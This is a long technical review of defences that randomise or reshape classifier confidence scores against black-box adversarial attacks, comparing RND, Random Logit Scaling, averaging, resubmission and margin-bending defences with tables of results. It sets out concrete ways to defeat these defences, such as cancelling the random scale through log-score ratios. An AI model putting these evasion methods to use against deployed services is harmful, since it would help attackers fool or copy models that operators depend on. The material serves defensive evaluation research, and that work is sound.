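The main ImageNet setting is θ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1. With a thousand classes, noise this strong makes an uncertain picture's label close to random. The largest of a thousand noise draws is typically about 0.32, so a picture with a top score of 0.29 keeps its label less than 40% of the time. Few ordinary pictures score that low, and measured accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. With θ above 0.6, it fell by close to 5 points.

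On 100 ImageNet pictures, the defence cut the success rate of targeted NES attacks from 100% to 8%, and of targeted SimBA attacks from 96.5% to 2%. But at the same setting, untargeted SimBA still succeeded on 96% of pictures and untargeted Square on 38%. Raising θ to 0.4 cut SimBA's rate to zero and Square's to 30%.

The choice of threshold probably explains part of this. When two classes tie for first place, neither can score above 0.5, but both can score above 0.3. An untargeted attacker can therefore cross from one class to the other when both score 0.45, without triggering noise. A threshold of 0.5 or more covers every tie, but it affects more ordinary pictures. At θ = 0.6, the Square attack's success rate fell to 15% and accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

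The noise can also help an attacker who will accept any wrong label on ImageNet. The attacker only has to push the top score below θ, and the defence will then return a wrong label more than half the time.

Later comparisons under the name "Boundary Defense" appear to test a simpler method. Javeri and colleagues describe their version as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the logits, with no threshold, and Dashtbani and colleagues also describe random noise on the logits. This baseline appears as "logit noise" in the tables below.

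### Multiplying every logit by the same number

Random Logit Scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues introduced, keeps the label fixed by construction. For each query, the defender

1. runs the model once to get the logits z₁, z₂, and so on;
2. draws one number m from a uniform distribution between a and b, both positive;
3. multiplies every logit by m;
4. applies softmax and returns the resulting scores.

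If z₁ is larger than z₂, then m·z₁ is larger than m·z₂ for any positive m. Softmax gives higher scores to larger logits, so all the classes keep their order, but the ratio between any two scores changes from p₁/p₂ to (p₁/p₂)ᵐ.

Take two classes with logits of 3 and 1:

| m | Scaled logits | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.76 |
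| 10 | 30 and 10 | 0.999999998 and 0.000000002 | 1.00 |

Someone who sends this image three times could get three very different levels of confidence, always with the same label.

Developers already use a fixed version of this operation, called temperature scaling, to correct networks that are too confident. They divide the logits by a constant T, which is the same as multiplying them by m = 1/T. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the scores become one-hot (1 for the top class and 0 for every other class) as T approaches zero, and equal across all classes as T grows without limit.

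### How the scaling misleads a search

In the two-class case, the returned margin depends only on m times the difference between the logits. Suppose an attacker finds a change that reduces this difference from 2 to 1.9. The queries before and after the change get separate values of m, so the change looks like a failure whenever the second value is more than about 5% larger than the first. With m between 0.5 and 10, this happens 47% of the time, so the attacker is nearly guessing. Even a change that halves the difference looks like a failure 22% of the time.

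Square suffers more than this, as it does under RND, because it never rechecks its best margin. Suppose one query gets m = 0.6 when the difference is 2. The returned margin is then 0.54 instead of the true 0.76. If the attacker later finds an image that reduces the difference to 1.5, that image will beat the recorded margin only if m is below 0.8. The chance of that is about 3% when m ranges up to 10, and 0.03% when it ranges up to 1,000.

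The experiments fit this account. Against the wider range, the Square attacks that succeeded did so early, after a mean of 92 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 14 on an ImageNet ResNet-50. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, lowering the minimum m from 0.5 to 0.1 cut Square's success rate from 69.3% to 57.9%, as expected if smaller values of m make the attacker's record more misleading.

Randomising only the scores cannot stop attacks that succeed without using them. Because the defence leaves the predicted label unchanged, an attacker can still fool the model with a lucky pattern. The stripes and large patches that Square tries first already change the label of many ImageNet pictures.

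### How much protection does it give?

Dashtbani and colleagues tested two ranges for m, using the same images, perturbation budget and 10,000-query limit as in their attacks on undefended networks. The table shows how many attacks succeeded on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Square succeeded on every image when this network was undefended.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter | ZO-signSGD |
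|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, ν = 0.02 | 3.44 points | 88.42% | 54.92% | 79.02% | 60.27% | 75.54% |
| Logit noise | 0.44 points | 87.41% | 51.1% | 66.19% | 43.12% | 79.61% |
| Random scaling, 0.5–10 | 0 | 79.36% | 25.73% | 59.85% | 18.83% | 64.22% |
| Random scaling, 0.5–1,000 | 0 | 73.03% | 1.56% | 43.05% | 17.85% | 65.36% |

The results for the ImageNet ResNet-50 were:

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter | ZO-signSGD |
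|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, ν = 0.02 | 2.1 points | 83.75% | 53.34% | 75.45% | 52.18% | 67.58% |
| Logit noise | 2.2 points | 78.42% | 82.29% | 87.78% | 76.45% | 71.45% |
| Random scaling, 0.5–10 | 0 | 57.82% | 54.21% | 59.55% | 24.47% | 51.81% |
| Random scaling, 0.5–1,000 | 0 | 56.88% | 27.54% | 48.52% | 21.41% | 48.47% |

Random scaling beat RND in nearly every column without losing any accuracy. Its advantage shrinks if the attacker can choose the attack. On the CIFAR-10 network, NES was the best choice against all four defences, and the wider range of m lowered its success rate to 73%, compared with 88% for RND. The improvement was more useful on ImageNet, where the attacker's best result fell from 84% against RND to 57% against random scaling. Averaging many comparisons before each step probably keeps NES effective against random scaling, as it does against RND.

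The Square success rates in the main table may also be too low. When Dashtbani and colleagues ran the attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images instead of 1,000, it succeeded on 69.3% with the narrower range and 53.0% with the wider one, both about ten points higher than in the table. A random sample of 1,000 images should rarely be off by more than three points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't give a result for RND on the full test set, so the size of the advantage over RND is uncertain too.

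Javeri and colleagues repeated the test with a limit of 1,000 queries and m between 0.5 and 10. Square succeeded on 47.31% of CIFAR-10 images and 59.82% of ImageNet images. The ImageNet figure is almost the same as with 10,000 queries, so the extra queries seem to have barely helped an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh is an author of both papers, so this isn't a fully independent check.

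The protection was much weaker when the attacker could make larger perturbations. With the ℓ∞ budget doubled to 0.1, Square succeeded on 93.78% of CIFAR-10 images with the narrower range and 85.48% with the wider one. BruSLe, an attack that changes a few pixels by any amount, succeeded on 94.09% and 79.36% respectively when it could alter 30 pixels. RND at ν = 0.02 did worse in both tests, with Square succeeding on 97.59% of images and BruSLe on 99.89%.

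### Who is harmed by unreliable confidence?

A score of 0.9 is useful if the model is right about 90% of the time when it gives that score. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this ideal. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. In practice, researchers group images with similar top scores, compare the average score in each group with the share of correct labels, and average the differences.

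Dashtbani and colleagues measured this error on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, along with the ℓ2 distance by which each defence moved the scores. The last column gives ℓ1 distances (the sum of the absolute changes), which Javeri and colleagues measured on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Defence | Calibration error | CIFAR-10: average change | CIFAR-10: largest change | ImageNet: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
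| None | 0.0268 | – | – | – |
| RND, ν = 0.01 | 0.0302 | 0.033 | 1.354 | 0.11 |
| RND, ν = 0.02 | 0.0454 | 0.087 | 1.413 | – |
| Feature noise | 0.0267 | 0.028 | 1.19 | – |
| Logit noise | 0.0263 | 0.024 | 1.075 | 0.26 |
| Random scaling, 0.5–10 | 0.0401 | 0.022 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Random scaling, 0.5–1,000 | 0.0448 | 0.027 | 0.791 | – |

On CIFAR-10, random scaling with the narrower range moved the scores least but increased the calibration error by half. Both can happen because the changes mostly go in the same direction. A scaling factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10 is above 1 about 95% of the time, so the defence nearly always raises the model's reported confidence.

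The average distance on CIFAR-10 was also low partly because the network was already very confident, so the scores had little room to rise. ImageNet networks are less confident, and random scaling moved their scores three times as far as input noise of 0.01 did.

The calibration error for the wider range almost equals the network's error rate. The ResNet-18 mislabels 4.47% of the test images, and a model that always reported a confidence of 1 would have a calibration error of 0.0447. The wider range therefore seems to make nearly every output one-hot. The same behaviour on an ImageNet network with 75% accuracy would produce a calibration error of about 0.25. Dashtbani and colleagues report calibration only for CIFAR-10, where this problem looks small.

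Randomising the scores most affects people who act on them. Suppose a clinic sends every image with a top score below 0.9 to a doctor. The two-class example above has a true score of 0.88 and should go to the doctor, but with m between 0.5 and 10 it would skip review 94% of the time. Even an image with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would skip review 48% of the time. Dashtbani and colleagues mention risks for medical decisions and for systems that use low confidence to detect inputs unlike the training data. They recommend the defence for services where the label matters more than the confidence.

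An operator can protect internal systems by letting them read the scores before scaling. Outside customers get only the scaled scores, which they can't correct because they don't know m.

Values of m closer to 1 would distort the scores less, but would probably also protect less. When Dashtbani and colleagues drew m from a normal distribution with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 5 and a minimum of 0.2, Square succeeded on 88.5% of images.

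### Can an attacker cancel the random number?

All the logits share the same m, so dividing one logit difference by another removes it:

(m·z₁ − m·z₂) / (m·z₁ − m·z₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

An attacker who sees only scores can still calculate this ratio. The logarithm of a score is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every class, and subtracting two logarithms removes that quantity. The attacker therefore calculates

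r = (log p₁ − log p₂) / (log p₁ − log p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three highest scores. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a mathematical study of temperature scaling, states the underlying identity: rescaling the logits has the same effect on the scores as rescaling their logarithms.

Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1. With m = 0.5, the scores are 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. With m = 1, they are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The margin rises from 0.40 to 0.73, but r is 0.67 both times. If the attacker then changes the input so that the logits become 3.9, 2.1 and 1, r falls to 0.62 whatever m the defender draws. The attacker can see this improvement with one query, without averaging.

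This requires at least three classes. With two, the attacker gets only m·(z₁ − z₂) and can't tell a small m from a small difference. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both have more than three classes.

The ratio r is also sensible to minimise, since it is positive while the model is right and reaches zero exactly where the top two classes tie. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, based a white-box attack on the same quantity, which they call the Difference of Logits Ratio. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the logits, because a network with very large logits can look robust when its gradients have simply rounded to zero. In their tests on 43 networks, attacks using the ordinary logit margin were never more than 5% better than those using the ratio, and were up to 21% worse.

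*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes another white-box attack that gets past a defence by rescaling the logits. Both attacks compute gradients from the model's weights, so they don't show what an attacker could achieve with only randomly scaled scores.

Random scaling corrupts the margin, but not a ratio that doesn't depend on m. This limits Dashtbani and colleagues' argument that random scaling works against score-based attacks in general because it corrupts the information that all such attacks' objectives use. Their appendices cover other norms, larger budgets, different distributions for m and attackers who average repeated answers, but neither the appendices nor Javeri and colleagues' adaptive tests include an attack that uses this ratio. The argument that such an attack could work is therefore based only on mathematical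 analysis, and nobody has yet shown how often it would succeed.

The ratio might work less well than the algebra suggests, because it also falls when the third class's score drops and the top two don't change. A search could waste queries on lowering that third score. An attacker could try dividing by the spread of all the logarithms instead, which would cancel m just as well and depend less on any one class.

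### What happens when the scores saturate

Large values of m make the cancellation harder because rounding can reduce the lower scores to zero. In the example with logits of 4, 2 and 1, m = 10 gives the second and third classes scores of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the service returns full floating-point numbers, the attacker can still calculate that r is 0.67. If it rounds to six decimal places, it returns 1, 0 and 0, so the attacker can't calculate r.

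How often this happens depends on what the service returns and on how far apart the logits are. The table assumes that the third class is 10 logits behind the first.

| What the service returns | Largest usable m | Usable answers, m from 0.5 to 10 | Usable answers, m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled logits | no limit | 100% | 100% |
| Scores as 32-bit numbers | about 8.7 | 87% | 0.8% |
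| Scores to six decimal places | about 1.45 | 10% | 0.1% |

The first row matters because the service returns the scaled logits in Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, although the rest of the paper describes confidence scores. If the service returns logits, saturation doesn't occur and the attacker can remove m from every answer.

With 32-bit scores and the narrower range, most answers remain usable to an attacker even when the margin looks saturated. The margin rounds to exactly 1 once the scaled lead of the top class exceeds about 17, but the attacker can still take the logarithm of the runner-up's tiny score. The wider range gives much better protection because an attacker, though able to recognise a usable answer, would need about 120 queries to get each one.

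Rounding the scores would strengthen the narrower range, and returning only the top two scores would prevent exact cancellation when there are more than three classes. Both changes give customers less information. With the wider range, customers already receive little more than the label, so an operator who accepts that could return only the label and give the attacker no scores to analyse.

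## What does an attacker gain by sending the same input many times?

An attacker who sends the same image to a per-query randomised defence a hundred times gets a hundred different answers. Averaging the scores cancels much of the noise, so the attacker can tell more reliably whether a trial change lowered the margin. Alternatively, the attacker can ignore the scores and resubmit the image until one random perturbation produces a wrong label.

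### Averaging the answers

Researchers call the averaging tactic expectation over transformation (EOT). Against RND, the attacker queries x and x + μu M times each and compares the two averages. For a linear margin, this divides the standard deviation of the noise by √M, so the error rate becomes

chance of a wrong sign = (1/π) · arctan(√(2/M) · ν/μ)

| Answers averaged per point, M | Queries per comparison | Wrong sign at ν/μ = 2 | Wrong sign at ν/μ = 20 |
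|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 39% | about 49% |
| 10 | 20 | about 23% | about 46% |
| 100 | 200 | about 9% | about 39% |

In this formula, making the trial step ten times larger has the same effect as averaging 100 answers but requires no extra queries. An attacker should therefore enlarge the step first and start averaging only when the margin curves too much for larger steps to help.

Whether averaging is worthwhile also depends on the type of attack. For gradient estimation, repeating each query M times reduces the number of directions needed, but each direction requires M times as many queries. The attack needs about M + 2(ν/μ)² times as many queries in total as it would against an undefended model. At ν/μ = 2, this factor is 9 without averaging, 18 with ten repeats and 108 with a hundred. The attacker does better to use the extra queries on new directions, because averaging over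 directions also cancels the defender's noise.

Repeated queries can help Square more, because averaging their scores makes the attack less likely to record a score that is low by chance and then reject real improvements.

### Does some of the protection survive unlimited averaging?

Qin and colleagues argue that it does. Their Theorem 2 covers gradient estimation with averaging and adds the assumption that the margin's curvature is limited, so that moving the image by a distance r changes the gradient by at most C·r. Their upper limit on the average squared gradient includes these two terms, each multiplied by the length of the attacker's moves:

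L² · C · d² · (1/2 + 2ν²/(μ²M))

C³ · d³ · ν⁴ · (M + 1)/(2μ²M)

As M, the number of answers the attacker averages, grows, the noise contribution to the first term disappears, but the second term shrinks only to C³d³ν⁴/(2μ²). Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging gives the attacker only limited help, especially when ν/μ is large.

This remainder comes from the curvature of the margin. Averaging many noisy answers gives the average margin over points around x, which can differ from f(x) by up to ½ν²Cd. If the margin is linear, C is zero and there is no remainder.

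The theorem doesn't show that this difference protects the model. The defended model always classifies a noisy version of the image, so it makes sense for the attacker to lower the average margin over the cloud. The differences at x and x + μu should be similar and mostly cancel when the attacker subtracts one average from the other, but the proof adds their worst cases together. An attacker can shrink the whole remainder by making smaller moves after each estimate. Like the theorems on attacks without averaging, this one gives only an upper limit.

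### Tests with fixed and growing budgets

Qin and colleagues tested averaging with ν = 0.02, using steps of 0.001 for gradient estimation and a patch setting of 0.1 for Square. The table shows the share of attacks that failed when the attacker had 10,000 queries in total, including repeats.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: M = 1 | CIFAR-10: M = 10 | ImageNet: M = 1 | ImageNet: M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
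| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49% |
| Square | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| SimBA (ℓ2 budget) | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

Averaging changed little for NES, as expected from the query count above. On ImageNet it slightly weakened the attack, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of steps. NES used 60 queries per estimate, so with ten repeats it had only enough queries for about 16 steps of 0.005 each, barely enough to reach the edge of an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

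Averaging cut Square's failure rate by more than half on both datasets. The true improvement may be smaller, because Qin and colleagues' supplement reports a failure rate of 21.5% without averaging for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 test. Under an ℓ2 budget, however, averaging raised Square's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 70.8% to 81.5%. Square needs several times as many queries under that budget even without a defence, so it has fewer to spare for repeats.

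When the query budget grew in proportion to the number of repeats, doubling the repeats from ten to twenty lowered NES's failure rate on CIFAR-10 only from 34.2% to 32.7%. Qin and colleagues take these shrinking gains as support for their theorem. The arctangent formula also predicts shrinking gains, since halving the noise takes four times as many repeats. Still, successful attacks with twenty repeats used an average of only 6,342 of the 200,000 queries allowed. The failed attacks seem to have stalled, possibly because NES used a fixed step size.

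Increasing the step size helped the NES attack much more than repeating queries did. On ImageNet, its failure rate was 31.3% with a step of 0.01 and no repeats, compared with 69.1% with the smaller step and ten repeats. With the larger step and fifteen repeats, the failure rate fell to 22.4%.

Another test by Qin and colleagues raises doubts about how much of the gain comes from averaging. They attacked several defences on ImageNet, querying each point five times. The failure rate of the NES attack fell from 20.5% to 11.7% against JPEG compression, and from 9.2% to 3.1% against a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels. Both defences are deterministic, so all five answers should have been identical and averaging them should have made no difference. The attacker must have gained from something else, such as more steps.

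### The 2026 test

Dashtbani and colleagues added averaging to the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The table shows how many attacks succeeded. The tests with one or ten answers per point used 2,000 images and a limit of 1,000 steps, and those with 25 or 100 used 1,000 images.

| Defence | 1 answer | 10 answers | 25 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, ν = 0.01 | 56.76% | 82.70% | 96.97% | 83.69% |
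| RND, ν = 0.02 | 57.01% | 74.17% | 94.94% | 84.92% |
| Feature noise | 58.90% | 71.59% | 84.89% | 83.85% |
| Logit noise | 56.51% | 69.91% | 87.18% | 84.36% |
| Random scaling, 0.5–10 | 40.48% | 55.48% | 62.45% | 74.07% |
| Random scaling, 0.5–1,000 | 36.34% | 42.53% | 75.73% | 73.24% |

With ten answers per point, Square succeeded on 82.70% of images against RND at ν = 0.01, up from 56.76%, but the attacker was also allowed ten times as many queries. In the main experiments, Square used 10,000 queries without averaging and succeeded on 89.84% of images against RND and 59.85% against random scaling with the narrower range. Both rates are higher than those with ten repeats, so the larger budget is enough to explain the rise.

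The success rate without averaging is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 76.10% rather than 56.76% for 1,000 queries against RND at ν = 0.01. It doesn't explain the difference.

The results for 25 answers per point are better evidence that averaging works. The attacker succeeded on 97% of images against RND, more than without averaging, even though it had only 400 steps if the paper's usual limit of 10,000 queries applied. With 100 answers per point, that limit would leave only 100 steps, which would explain why success against RND fell to 84%.

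Random Logit Scaling held up better than the other defences, but averaging weakened it too. An attacker who can choose the number of repeats succeeds on about three-quarters of images with either range. For the wider range, the success rate barely rises between one and ten repeats, then jumps from 42.53% to 75.73% between ten and 25. That jump is hard to explain by averaging alone and needs to be re-tested. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeats could remove the randomness, but argue that this would require many more queries and make the attack easier to detect.

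### When averaging is not the best use of repeats

Averaging the scores is an inefficient way to attack random scaling. In the two-class example with m between 0.5 and 10, the attacker needs to notice that the difference between the logits has fallen from 2 to 1.9. With 20 answers at each point, an attacker who averages the margins still gets the comparison wrong about 45% of the time.

The attacker could instead take the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores, which equals m times the logit difference, and keep the largest of the 20 values. Since m is at most 10, the largest value will usually be close to ten times the true difference. The error rate falls to about 17% with 20 answers and about 4% with 50. The method works even with two classes, where the attacker can't divide one logit difference by another. It requires scores precise enough to show the runner-up's tiny value. Dashtbani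 and colleagues tested only averaging, not this method.

A defence with only a few possible outputs is even easier to undo. Fu and colleagues considered a defence that randomly returns one of two values for each input, but rejected it because an attacker can repeat the query until both values appear. They chose a fixed rule instead.

Repeats are less useful for copying a model than for fooling it on one particular image. *CREDIT* (2026), which adds Gaussian noise to help owners prove that a model has been stolen, points out that a copier needs answers to many different inputs. With a fixed number of queries, sending each input ten times leaves only a tenth as many inputs to learn from. An attacker who wants to fool the model on one image doesn't need this variety, because only the margin near that image matters.

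### Resubmitting until one draw goes wrong

An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can keep resubmitting the same image and doesn't need to learn anything from the scores. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

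If the defence labels an input correctly with probability p on each query, independently of the other queries, the chance that it labels the input correctly all N times is pᴺ. For p = 0.99, this is 0.90 after 10 queries, 0.37 after 100 and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

Suppose 1,000 images all have p = 0.99. If the operator draws the noise once and reuses it, about 990 images will always get the right label and about ten will always get a wrong one, no matter how many times the attacker sends them. If the operator draws fresh noise for each query, only about 366 images will get the right label on all of 100 tries.

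The fixed draw is better on average over the images, but not for every image. The ten unlucky images fail at the first attempt, while fresh noise would give each of them a 37% chance of surviving all 100 attempts. Lucas and colleagues write their inequality as if it held for each input, but their argument proves it only for the average.

An attacker who resubmits the same image to RND must still bring it close to the decision boundary. At ν = 0.02, even a thousand tries are likely to succeed only on images within about 0.06 of the boundary, so resubmission reduces the perturbation needed by very little compared with an ℓ2 budget of 1.

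The effect on unaltered images is larger. If a single pass changes 4.2% of labels, as on Fu and colleagues' WideResNet, and images are spread evenly near the decision boundary, about a quarter of unaltered images would get a wrong label at least once in 100 tries.

Resubmission helps only an attacker who needs to succeed once, and it can't work against Random Logit Scaling, which never changes the label.

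### Does voting prevent this?

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of resubmission on randomised smoothing. They used a network trained with noise to classify 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They divided the results into groups of n and took a majority vote in each group. They used the share of groups with a wrong majority to calculate how many images would be classified correctly every time if submitted repeatedly. They compared this with a version that reuses the same n noise patterns for every image.

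Accuracy stayed constant with reused noise however many times the attacker tried, but with fresh noise it fell as the number of attempts rose. It ended up lower with fresh noise than with reused noise for every n tested, including n = 100. The case n = 1 is a per-query randomised defence.

Voting over many noisy copies of an image makes errors rarer, but can't rule them out when the vote is likely to be close. Suppose that 60% of an image's noisy copies get the right label and the other 40% all get the same wrong label. The wrong label wins a vote over 100 copies only about 1.7% of the time, but an attacker who can trigger 100 separate votes has about an 82% chance of getting the wrong label at least once.

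### How much robustness comes from fresh noise?

Lucas and colleagues also attacked fixed-noise versions of three defences with the white-box gradient method. The fixed and random versions of smoothing were about equally robust once each vote included five or more copies. Fixing the noise also made little difference to the robustness of a defence that adds noise and then uses an energy-based model to make the image more typical.

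DiffPure lost more accuracy under attack when its noise was fixed. It adds noise to an image, then cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classification. This accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it matched the fresh-noise version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step.

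The loss of 21 percentage points with one pattern is still large. The recovery with two or three patterns might also be smaller against an attacker who knew the patterns and averaged the gradients over all of them. The paper doesn't report such an attack on DiffPure.

These results don't show whether RND should use fixed noise, because RND works by corrupting comparisons between scores, and a white-box attacker can compute gradients without making those comparisons. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness makes query-based black-box attacks harder. They also point out that smoothing loses its certificate if the attacker knows the fixed noise, since the proof relies on fresh random samples.

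### What happens if the operator fixes the draw?

The simplest way to stop both averaging and resubmission is to use one noise pattern v for every input. But a score-based attacker then receives

f(x + μu + νv) − f(x + νv)

Because the same noise appears in both answers, the attacker sees the exact change in the margin at a slightly shifted image. The attacker no longer needs to average, and RND offers almost no protection, as was the case for the single fixed purifier in Guo and colleagues' tests. In Random Logit Scaling, a fixed m is ordinary temperature scaling, which preserves the direction of every change in a two-class margin.

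A better option is to make one random draw for each input and reuse it whenever that input is repeated. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) used this approach against membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's scores to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. MemGuard adds a specially designed noise vector to the true scores with a probability p that depends on the input, and otherwise returns the scores unchanged.

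If MemGuard made a new choice for each query, the attacker could repeat the query, see both sets of scores and count how often each appeared. Someone who knows the method can calculate p from the distance between the two sets, and then identify the true scores by their frequency. Jia and colleagues prevent this in three steps. The defender

1. rounds each value of the input;
2. computes a hash of the rounded input, which is a number that changes unpredictably if any rounded value changes;
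3. uses the hash as the seed for the random choice.

The same input then always gets the same answer. The rounding is meant to stop an attacker from getting a new draw by changing the input slightly.

The attacker is allowed to know MemGuard's hash function, because p stays hidden when they see only one set of scores. But RND would need a secret key, because without one an attacker could calculate the noise added to each query and treat it as part of the trial step, making the score differences informative again.

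### The problem of near-duplicates

Even with a secret key, a hash of the exact image stops only exact repeats. An attacker can change one pixel value by a single brightness step, which barely affects the margin but produces a new random draw. Averaging the answers to 100 near-duplicates made this way is almost as good as averaging the answers to 100 exact repeats, and near-duplicates also work for resubmission.

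Rounding pixel values before hashing makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the defender groups the 256 brightness levels into 16 bands of 16. About one value in eight, or roughly 380 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, will be next to the border of another band. Moving any one of them across the border by a single brightness level changes the hash. An attacker who knows the bands can therefore make a huge number of near-duplicates with different noise.

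Wider bands leave fewer values near a border, but they also make x and x + μu more likely to round to the same image. When that happens, both get the same noise, and the attacker again sees the exact change in the margin. Rounding can't fully solve both problems, because nearby images must share a draw to prevent averaging but have different draws to corrupt comparisons. It suits MemGuard better, because an attacker there wants the true scores for one record and isn't following small changes around it.

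### The argument for determinism in ADS-C

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) argue in *ADS-C* that "any defense that randomizes per query is invertible by repetition". Their defence is meant to stop people from training a copy of a classifier on its scores. It alters the scores in a direction that should harm the copy's training, and limits the change for each input so that the top label stays the same. The alteration depends only on the input and on networks that the defender keeps fixed, so sending exactly the same input again reveals nothing new.

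The defence reduced the accuracy of copied models by 17.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 points on CIFAR-10, without changing the original model's accuracy. In these tests, the attacker sent each of 50,000 training images to the model once.

The claim that an attacker can recover the original margin by repeating a query is too broad for RND. Averaging the responses gives the average margin over noisy images, although that is usually enough for an evasion attacker. The results also don't show that a deterministic defence can stop such an attacker, who compares many slightly different versions of one image. The defence would have to make those comparisons misleading without adding noise, which some defences try to do by reshaping the scores.

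Ullah and Khojasteh also consider versions of ADS-C that deliberately change some labels, with any random choice made once per input, so the same inputs always get the wrong label. They argue that this is preferable to inconsistent answers, and it does make errors easier to reproduce and investigate. But a customer whose image is mislabelled can't get the right label by submitting it again.

### Can the operator detect the repeats instead?

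An operator could keep drawing new randomness for each query and block anyone who sends the same image too often. Storing a hash of each query makes exact repeats easy to find. Finding near-duplicates requires comparing each new image with earlier ones. Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can leave long intervals between queries, which forces the defender to keep and search a long history.

Limiting queries per account is not enough either. Ullah and Khojasteh cite Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign to copy its Claude models, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. An attacker who needs 10,000 queries for one image could use far fewer accounts and still send only a handful of queries from each.

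## Do deterministic changes to the scores hold up better than random ones?

A deterministic defence gives the same answer whenever a query is repeated exactly, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging the answers. But unlike RND with fixed noise, it must also make the attacker's real improvements look like failures. A deterministic rule applied after the model has run can leave every predicted label unchanged.

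The drawback of a fixed rule is that an attacker who knows the rule and its settings may be able to work backwards from the returned scores to the true ones. With a random defence, even an attacker who knows the method and its settings can't predict the next draw.

### Bending the margin

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed the best-known defence of this kind. It changes the margin between the top two logits, which an attacker who sees only scores can calculate by subtracting their logarithms. The defence divides the range of possible margins into intervals of width τ, usually 6, and reverses the slope inside each one. If L is the true margin and b is the lower end of its interval, the linear version aims to return a margin of

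2b + τ − L

Suppose an attacker lowers the true margin from 6.1 to 5.9. The returned margin falls from 11.9 to 0.1, so the attacker keeps the change. Lowering the true margin further now raises the returned margin, to 1 when the true margin is 5 and to 5 when it is 1. Every further improvement therefore looks like a failure, unless a single change takes the true margin from 5.9 to below zero.

The sine version replaces these abrupt drops with a smooth wave. With α = 0.7, its formula simplifies to

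L + ατ · sin(2πL/τ)

As the true margin L falls from 6, the returned margin falls to 0.19 at L = 4.28, rises to 5.81 at L = 1.72, and then falls to zero. Chen and colleagues designed this version to counter attackers who notice the reversed slope and search the other way.

The defence is also meant to make the model's confidence more accurate. It sets a target for the top score using temperature scaling, then adjusts the logits over 100 optimisation steps to approach both that target and the target margin. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the linear version reduced the calibration error from 3.52% to 2.46%. Temperature scaling alone might have done as well, but random scaling and RND both make calibration worse. Dashtbani and colleagues also found that the sine version reduced the error from 0.0268 to 0.0220 on a ResNet-18.

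The protection is strong against an attacker who doesn't adapt. Chen and colleagues ran Square for 2,500 queries on the WideResNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 80.6% with the linear version, compared with 67.4% for adversarial training, 49.2% for RND and 0.1% for no defence. QueryNet, an attack that trains substitute models on the answers it receives, reduced accuracy to 49.6%.

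Extra queries barely help an unadapted attacker against the sine version. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000 raised Square's success rate against this version from 44.0% to 46.2%. Against RND at ν = 0.01, the same increase raised it from 76.1% to 86.4%.

### Reversing the search

Chen and colleagues tested two informed attacks, one that always searched in the opposite direction and one that tried both directions. The attacks reduced the linear version's accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3% and 62.9% respectively. The sine version's accuracy fell only from 78.3% to about 76.5%. However, each attack had only 100 queries. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers wouldn't normally know which defence they faced and would need many queries to find out.

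In 2026, two groups separately published a better tactic. The attacker lowers the returned margin until several attempts in a row fail, then switches to raising it, and switches back after another run of failures. Dashtbani and colleagues call this the Pendulum attack and switch after 5 or 10 failures. Fu and colleagues call it the reverse tactic and switch after 23.

This works because the sine curve has only one valley and one peak in each interval. An attacker stuck in the valley at a true margin of 4.28 can climb to the peak at 1.72 and from there lower the returned margin to zero. The attacker can also climb out on the wrong side, back towards 6, so the tactic wastes many queries.

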